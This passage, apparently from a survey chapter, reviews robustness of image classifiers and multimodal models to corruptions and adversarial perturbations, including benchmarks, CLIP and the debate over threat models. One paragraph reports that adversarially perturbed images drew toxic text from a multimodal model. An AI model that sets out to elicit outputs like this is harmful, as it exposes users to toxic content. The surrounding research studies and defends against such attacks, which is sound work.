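If an average over many corruptions is a poor predictor, a better selection might do more. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and measured how far training on one protects a network from another. Let $R^m_c$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. Network $m_1$ has trained on corruption $c_1$, network $m_2$ on $c_2$, and network $s$ only on clean images. The overlap of the two corruptions is

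$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2} - R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2} - R^{s}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1} - R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1} - R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested one. An overlap of 1 means the two kinds of training work equally well on average, and 0 means neither helps with the other corruption.

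Laugros and colleagues sorted the corruptions into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five of these correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. They checked the groups with 21 ImageNet models. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

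They then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the groups and calculated how well the models' average loss of accuracy on each one correlated with their loss on natural test sets. The figures for random benchmarks are averages over 1,000 of them:

| Synthetic benchmark | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 3 corruptions each | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.651 | 0.668 |
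| 6 groups, 1 corruption each | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.695 | 0.716 |
| 6 groups, 3 corruptions each | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.725 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.642 | 0.565 | 0.857 | 0.807 | 0.641 | 0.702 |

Benchmarks of six corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better when they covered all six groups than when they covered two. Adding more corruptions per group also helped, and so did keeping the groups the same size. In benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the mean correlation was 0.740 when the groups were the same size and 0.680 when their sizes were most unequal. ImageNet-C, which has many types of noise and blur, did noticeably worse than the broadest benchmarks on artwork and sketches. It did better on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

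*A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites this study as evidence that the weak correlation found by Taori and colleagues (0.24) becomes much stronger with a broad range of corruptions. But Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness, which removes the influence of standard accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues correlated plain losses of accuracy. With plain losses, ImageNet-C already has a correlation of 0.857 with ImageNetV2, so a better choice of corruptions cannot explain most of the difference from 0.24. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable standard accuracies, but the models ranged from a ResNet-18 to a much larger network pre-trained on web pictures. They can attribute to variety only the rise in the mean correlation from 0.702 for ImageNet-C to 0.748, which is useful but modest.

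### Adversarial training and misleading backgrounds

Robustness to some natural shifts may conflict with adversarial robustness. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can get many cows right by recognising grass. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. They call the features of the object itself core features.

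In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious cues. Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ using weights $\theta$. An adversary with budget $\epsilon$ can raise the squared error to

$$\max_{\delta}\,(Y - \langle X + \delta, \theta\rangle)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

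$\|\theta\|_q$ is the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 adversary and the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity adversary. Training against either adversary therefore favours small weights as well as accurate predictions.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious one carry almost the same information in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone has an L2 norm of 1. Putting a weight of 0.5 on each feature gives nearly the same predictions but lowers the L2 norm to 0.71, so an L2 adversary can do less damage. The weights sum to 1 either way, so using the spurious feature doesn't help against an L-infinity adversary. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on that feature alone gives nearly the same predictions, and an L-infinity adversary can do less damage.

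Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, using both norms and five budgets for each. Compared with ordinary networks, these networks kept about the same share of their standard accuracy on ImageNet-C but a smaller share on ObjectNet. This fits the theory, because ObjectNet changes the background while ImageNet-C leaves the object in its usual setting. But ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint, which may have contributed to the loss.

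Two other tests isolate the effect of the background better by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 takes the new background from either another picture of the same class or a random picture, and the difference in accuracy shows how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger difference than the matching ordinary network. For the ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. Only five of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger difference, no more than expected if L-infinity training had no effect. In the other test, which places water birds and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, all ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity networks had larger differences. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore strong for L2 training and weak for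 L-infinity training, as the theory suggests. In both tests, the effect mostly grew with the budget.

Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious cue can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green depending on the class. Networks were more accurate under attack when the tint matched the class more consistently in training, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures.

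Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions to the trade-off at small perturbation budgets. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, both Gaussian. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how easily each feature separated the classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested the second classifier on balanced data, where the spurious feature does not help predict the label.

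The perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, small compared with the features' standard deviation of 1, improved accuracy on the balanced data when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training. When the spurious feature was almost always right, they improved accuracy only if the core feature was easier to learn, and lowered it if the spurious feature was easier. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Standard adversarial training on the same artificial data gave matching results. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, where it is hard to measure how separable a feature is. Their result shows that the trade-off can be avoided under some conditions, but not how often real images meet them.

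### Adversarial robustness on shifted data

All these studies measured accuracy on shifted images, but an adversary can attack those images too. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured adversarial robustness on 23 types of shifted data, including the 15 standard corruptions and natural test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Most of its 706 models were adversarially trained.

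Average adversarial robustness was lower on shifted images than on ordinary test images, by 18 points for L-infinity models on CIFAR-10, 20 points for L2 models on CIFAR-10 and 27 points for L-infinity models on ImageNet. The loss varied a good deal between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, it was 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 9 in Gaussian noise. Fog and low contrast are also the corruptions on which adversarial training most reduces ordinary accuracy. One method was an exception in noise, where its robustness fell by 46 points.

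Adversarial robustness on ordinary images predicted adversarial robustness on shifted ones almost perfectly. Across the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, each extra point on ordinary images went with 0.64 points on natural shifts and 0.79 on corruptions, so progress on the standard adversarial test only partly carried over to shifted data. Li and colleagues extended the linear trend for ImageNet and predicted that existing training methods could reach an adversarial robustness of at most 43% on shifted data. That prediction depends on future models following the same trend, and some of the best models already departed from it on noise, fog and low contrast.

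Li and colleagues also tested two CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had trained for robustness to corruptions. In this table, the columns for shifted data give equal weight to corruptions and natural shifts, and the attacks have the usual L-infinity budget:

| Network | Ordinary images (% correct) | Shifted images (% correct) | Ordinary, under attack (% correct) | Shifted, under attack (% correct) |
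|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most adversarially robust (2023) | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 44.5 |
| Second most robust (2023) | 95.2 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 43.3 |
| 111th most robust (2020) | 83.3 | 65.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |
| Trained for corruptions (2021) | 96.6 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained for corruptions (Kireev and colleagues) | 94.8 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The networks trained for corruptions were the most accurate on shifted images but had almost no adversarial robustness at this attack budget. The second most robust network came within 1.3 points of Kireev and colleagues' network on shifted images and still classified most ordinary images correctly under attack. A network can therefore have both high adversarial robustness and good accuracy on shifted images. However, the networks differ in size and training data, so the table cannot show how much adversarial training contributed.

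## Corruption and adversarial tests for models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, whose pictures are mostly clean, so ImageNet-C measured their accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions such as noise and fog. Many newer models are trained on billions of web images, including grainy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. If one in a thousand pictures in a collection of two billion is blurred, the model has trained on two million blurred pictures, more than the total number in the ImageNet training set. High accuracy on blurred test images is still useful, but it no longer shows how well the model would handle a type of degradation absent from its training data.

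LAION is a family of public collections of web images and their accompanying text. Li and colleagues, who built the LAION-C benchmark (a different team from the one behind *OODRobustBench*), searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar pictures for all four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Overlap with web data is also a problem for natural test sets. Li and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023 and 2024), who found that test sets defined by an image's style overlap with LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images.

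### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that each image's representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify an image, it compares the image with a short description of each class and picks the closest match.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the original CLIP models lost only about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the size of the training set (400 million images), the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss.

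To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained some networks on these pictures with the recovered text as captions, in the same way as CLIP, and others with the usual class labels. On a plot of accuracy under distribution shift against standard accuracy, the caption-trained networks fell on roughly the same line as other ImageNet models, so captions alone added little or no effective robustness.

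They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied set of 15 million captioned pictures but removing most of the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on class labels they made by searching the captions for class names. This network used no language model and was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied web images that nobody has labelled by hand.

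Their evidence against language as the cause of CLIP's robustness is stronger than their evidence against dataset size. They ruled out size because earlier experiments had found that training on smaller random samples of existing datasets didn't change effective robustness. Those experiments don't show what happens when a dataset grows to 400 million images. Their caption-trained networks were also weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses these experiments and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

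Even if varied data is the cause, it could work in two ways. The model may have learned features that hold up under new conditions, or it may have already trained on pictures like those in the test. Fang and colleagues tested only natural shifts and did not try to separate these explanations. Separating them requires test images unlike anything in the training data.

### Six distortions designed to be unfamiliar

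LAION-C is an attempt to provide such images. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a patch of another picture that has a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture with short vertical strokes.
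- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures on top.
- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of the squares of a 14 by 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern.

The test set contains 131,040 images, made by applying six distortions at five strengths each to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Fifty-eight vision models were then tested on these images.

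Li and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, and each has a weakness. One reason is that their search found many pictures resembling ImageNet-C, but this doesn't show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the web. Photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures are established styles of digital art, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a public tool for making glitched images.

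The same models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but this gap could also reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. LAION-C's stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, which would make it hard to recognise even for a model that had seen many stickers. Li and colleagues also chose the distortion strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance at the highest level, so the test was partly designed to produce low scores.

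The remaining check compares the image collections directly, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every image into a list of features. If the features of two collections have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance between the collections is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

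The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. However, this measure describes each collection as a whole. If 0.01% of two billion training images were mosaics, they would hardly affect the mean or the covariance, but the model would still have trained on 200,000 of them. Mintun and colleagues' experiments with mixed training data suggest that a small share of relevant examples can be enough. The distance also depends on the network that computes the features, which was itself a CLIP model.

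A fourth experiment, run by Li and colleagues, gives a better idea of how much familiarity with a corruption matters. To show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-based network on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines (from 19% to 90% at the highest strength), while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. A high score on a corruption can therefore come almost entirely from having trained on it.

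Even so, ImageNet-C scores give some indication of how models handle stranger distortions. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both.

### Models compared with people

For a human comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted pictures, for 11,400 answers in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Each student saw two of the distortions, so about six people tried each one. "Best person" in this table means the best of those roughly six people for each distortion. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 6.25%.

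| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best per­son |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
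| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Mean of the six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

The best model, EVA-G, beat the best people by 12 points on average. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks generalised to new distortions much less well than people did. The two general-purpose models were gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gemini-1.5-pro-002, both from 2024, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

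EVA-G's lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. It did worse than the best people on the other three. Li and colleagues suggest that models may recognise heavily covered objects from bits of background that remain visible. They also point out that the EVA networks were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, so covered objects may not have been so different from their training data. This training can't be the whole explanation, because a BEiT v2 network trained in a similar way scored 44% on stickers but only 12% on shapes.

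The figures for shapes and stickers also need some caution. Li and colleagues report in one place that the network they later fine-tuned had an accuracy of 64% on shapes before fine-tuning, but their results for the five separate strengths average 12%. For stickers, the two figures are 25% and 45%.

Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

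$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. The values were at most about 0.45. For a model and a person who are each right half the time, a value of 0.4 means they are both right or both wrong on 70% of pictures, compared with 50% by chance.

Training on web images did not guarantee a good score either. Three networks scored between 85.4% and 85.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On LAION-C, the one trained on LAION with the CLIP method scored 36.4%, while the other two, trained only on ImageNet or its larger version, scored 42.2% and 47.1%. The CLIP network divided pictures into larger patches, which may account for some of the difference. Its developers had also fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning steadily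 reduces effective robustness. These results don't show how CLIP would do without fine-tuning.

### Corrupted images in multimodal models

Multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in text. Most of the open ones pass the image through an image encoder, often from CLIP, and feed the result to a language model. *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) tests 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 types of image change. It applies 42 of them at three strengths, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

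The models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. They could often answer correctly from the text alone, so they were also tested without the images. In the main comparison of nine models, seeing the image raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Corrupting the images therefore had much less room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of the mild corruption settings, depending on the model, lowered the score by at most one point. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture, and upsampling, a resampling operation, did the most damage. The largest drop for any model was 34 points. At full strength, upsampling removed on average 66% of the benefit of having an image.

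How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor predictor of how far the models' scores fell. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at full strength, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of the loss from flipping and inverting may not reflect a weakness in the models, because these changes can alter the right answer to a question about position or colour.

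Familiarity would explain part of this pattern, since dark and compressed pictures are common on the web and upside-down ones are rare. The researchers suggest instead that the pattern arises because most image encoders cut the picture into small patches, and warping or resampling changes the structure inside each patch, whereas darkening leaves it intact. Resampled pictures are not rare on the web, which supports their patch explanation, but the benchmark has no experiment that separates the two.

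Training can reduce the damage. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, corrupted the encoder's output during training instead of the picture itself. They replaced some patch representations $z$ with a noisy mixture,

$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \tau)\,z + \tau\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\tau$ is a random strength, and they hid other patches completely. The model then had to recover the clean features as well as answer the question. With noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption applied to the test pictures, it kept higher accuracy than the baselines and lost less, at both moderate and severe levels. This resembles Gaussian augmentation, but the noise was never in the pixels, so the model cannot simply have adapted to noisy pictures.

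### Adversarial attacks on web-trained encoders

Better performance on corrupted images has not made these models hard to attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several image encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and fairly small open model. They scored answers to questions by accuracy and captions by CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100. The scores for attacked images are from their strongest attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

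| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, under attack | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| ViT-L, adversarially trained on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

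The model with standard CLIP was useless under attack, even though its encoder had been trained on hundreds of millions of varied images. The half-space model roughly explains why tolerating noise doesn't protect it. These encoders take images of 336 by 336 pixels, and changing every value by 8/255 moves such an image an L2 distance of 18.3. If a flat boundary that gives equal weight to every pixel value were that far away, the error rate in the most severe Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C ($\sigma = 0.38$) would be below $10^{-500}$, which is far lower than any measurable improvement on noisy images could bring it.

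Large-scale adversarial training helped far more. The encoder in the last row has the same architecture as the standard CLIP encoder, so size cannot explain the difference. It scored about four points lower than standard CLIP on clean captions and under three points lower on clean questions. Adversarial training usually lowers performance on clean images, but this loss nearly disappeared for captions with a larger encoder of the same kind. That encoder matched standard CLIP on clean captions (100.0) and scored 44.2 under attack.

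Malik and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training on images and text together at web scale. The encoder trained only on ImageNet did much worse, but it was also smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. They also adversarially trained the full multimodal model but kept its encoder fixed. With standard CLIP as the encoder, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and added no robustness. With the robust encoder, it raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

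The robust encoders also led to fewer toxic responses. Malik and colleagues combined attacked images with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the model produced 573 toxic responses with standard CLIP and 217 with the robust encoder.

On common corruptions, adversarial training had much the same mixed effects as in small networks. This table gives the percentage of the caption score lost between the mildest and the most severe level of each corruption:

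| Corruption | Standard CLIP | FARE | ViT-L, web-scale adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 |

The web-scale robust encoder did slightly better than standard CLIP on noise, glass blur and compression, but far worse in fog and at low contrast. Adversarial training also did the most harm on those two corruptions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so more data has not removed this weakness. The losses are measured from the mildest corruption instead of the clean image, so they leave out any damage the mildest corruption had already done.

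In question answering, the average losses were nearly equal. Standard CLIP lost 12.7% on one set and 12.5% on another, while the robust encoder lost 13.9% and 13.2%. The robust encoder still lost more in fog and at low contrast on both sets. The gap may be smaller partly because the language model can answer some questions without a clear picture.

Malik and colleagues also used standard CLIP's tolerance of noise as a defence. Adding random noise to an attacked picture before passing it to the model raised scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of the robust encoders, and clean performance hardly changed. The noise disrupted the adversarial perturbation more than it disrupted the picture. The defence worked even against attacks that accounted for random noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against an adversary who knows the whole defence and adapts to it.

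## Arguments over where research effort should go

A defence that fails against an adaptive attacker may still be good enough, depending on who might attack the model and what they can do. Security researchers call a description of these attackers and their abilities a threat model. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker receives a photograph and may change it by at most a fixed amount, ε. Much of the argument about research priorities is over whether any real attacker faces that restriction.

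### What real attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input:

| What the input has to be | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | No compelling example found |
| The same content as a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
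| Something that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an invisible change. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, don't mind if the picture is cropped, so the uploader can alter it visibly. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, but they can usually succeed even when their changes are noticeable.

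Papers on defences often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway.

An even simpler method is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. With an error rate of $e$, this takes $1/e$ attempts on average. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the ordinarily trained one, so the attacker would need about 8 attempts instead of 21. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images should count as making a system less secure, unless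 its inventors can justify the trade-off for a particular threat model.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that an attacker cares less about the number of errors than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A one-step gradient attack reaches only a tiny part of image space, yet it fools most undefended networks. In his view, researchers should weigh clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy according to how often they expect attacks.

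Figures from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, show what this means in practice. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 94.85% of clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained one scored 83.83% and 46.34%. If a share $a$ of all inputs are attacks, the two networks make equally many mistakes when

$$94.85\,(1-a) = 83.83\,(1-a) + 46.34\,a$$

which gives $a \approx 0.19$. Adversarial training therefore pays only if attacks make up about a fifth of the inputs. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to 2.3%. Both figures assume that attackers stay within the perturbation budget.

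### The case for testing on corruptions

Ford and colleagues argued for reporting corruption results alongside adversarial ones, partly because corruption accuracy is easier to measure reliably. Hundreds of papers on adversarial defences had been published since 2013, but they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

Measurement has improved since then, thanks to standard attacks such as AutoAttack, but the problem remains. One network that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 33% under twenty steps of PGD and 0% under a different attack. The argument's main weakness is that an easy test may not measure what matters. Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained network kept the right label on 99.12% of small random changes to images it had classified correctly, but scored 0% under AutoAttack.

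Their other reason was that adversarial tests miss some failures, such as those in fog and at low contrast. Gilmer and Hendrycks took this further in 2019, in a response to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks use features that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. Gilmer and Hendrycks replied that this is a special case of a familiar problem, which is that networks rely on superficial patterns in their training data and fail when those patterns change. They saw a small worst-case perturbation as only one of many possible changes, and wanted researchers to build harder and more varied test sets instead of concentrating on gradient attacks.

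As evidence, they cited a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% in fog. Those figures are for the most severe contrast setting in Ford and colleagues' original table. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in the most severe fog, so the mistake does not affect the argument.

Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand, but they wanted to find out which features models use and whether people would recognise them. Perturbations that people cannot see help with this, because if one changes the label, the network must be using something that people don't. Finding other kinds of incomprehensible features would only support their view. The narrowness of these perturbations is therefore a good reason not to treat adversarial accuracy as a general measure of robustness, but a weak objection to studying them. Gilmer and colleagues had made the same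 exception in 2018 by limiting their criticism to work that claimed to improve security.

### The case for continuing adversarial research

Average performance is a poor measure of security when an attacker can pick the worst input. Taori and colleagues found that synthetic robustness hardly predicted robustness on new photographs, but they wrote that they did not intend this result as a reason to stop research on adversarial examples or corruptions. They called adversarial examples "a genuine security problem", whether or not these are related to natural shifts.

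It is hard to decide which inputs the worst case should cover, because a guarantee for one set of changes may give no protection against another. Gilmer and colleagues took the adversarially trained MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget, and gave the attacker more freedom. When they altered only background pixels and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy was 0%. An attacker with no knowledge of the network could also fool it by drawing a line across the image at random, which took a median of six attempts.

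Recent work on the adversarial side accepts much of this criticism. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) maintains that a meaningful evaluation needs a formal threat model, consisting of a measure of perturbation size and a limit on that size. It treats the usual norms as a natural starting point but fundamentally limited, because they count every direction alike and apply the same limit to every image. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but usually produces a large change in any of these norms. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to start from norms and refine them or to start from real attacks on real systems.

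### Can a classifier that fails in noise be secure?

Ford and colleagues also made the stronger claim that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust to average corruptions. This is clearly true if the attacker may corrupt the image visibly, and it can be shown without geometry. If a model misclassifies 1% of randomly corrupted images, an attacker who tries random corruptions will succeed after about 100 attempts on average.

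The claim is too strong for an attacker limited to small changes. Under the half-space model, errors in noise imply nearby errors, but this does not necessarily hold when the boundary curves, as it does in the adversarially trained MNIST network. Even with a flat boundary, robustness to small changes does not require perfect accuracy in noise, since a boundary at a distance of 0.5 gives an error rate of 0.6% in noise with $\sigma = 0.2$.

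The reverse inference, from a good score in noise to security, is much less reliable. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. If $N$ noisy copies of an image produce no errors, the true error rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. The linear formula turns this into a distance:

| Noisy copies of one image, all labelled correctly | Highest plausible error rate | Distance to a flat boundary, at least |
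|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.45 |
| 10,400,000 | 0.00003% | 0.50 |

Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to measure such low error rates. Suppose a test uses one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images. The expected number of errors is 0.003 for a network whose flat boundary is 0.5 from every image, and 0.3 for one whose boundary is 0.4 away. The test will most likely find no errors for either network, so it cannot distinguish them.

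Stronger noise makes the test more sensitive. At $\sigma = 0.2$, about 480 error-free copies would be enough to establish a distance of 0.5. But few networks are that accurate in heavy noise, and the boundary would have to be flat over a larger region for the estimate to hold. No number of samples can rule out a small pocket of errors close to the image.

The noise-trained network of Zhang and colleagues shows how far robustness to random noise can exceed robustness to adversarial changes. For 94.9% of the images it classified correctly, it also classified at least 99% of randomly perturbed copies correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 0.03. This noise has a standard deviation of only 0.017 per pixel value, so under the half-space model a 1% error rate puts the decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.04. An adversary who can change every value by 0.03 can move the image by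 1.66, so the network's 0% accuracy under AutoAttack is unsurprising.

### Optimising for a fixed list

If researchers switched to corruption benchmarks, they might optimise for those instead. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its title for cases where a system improves on one specified measure but gets worse at its main task or on other measures. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both fit this description when they lower accuracy in fog or at low contrast.

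A related problem is that some gains hardly extend beyond the benchmark. Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its ImageNet-C improvement on unfamiliar corruptions. Goodfellow and others had introduced small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues had already complained that the best solutions simply optimised the measure and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

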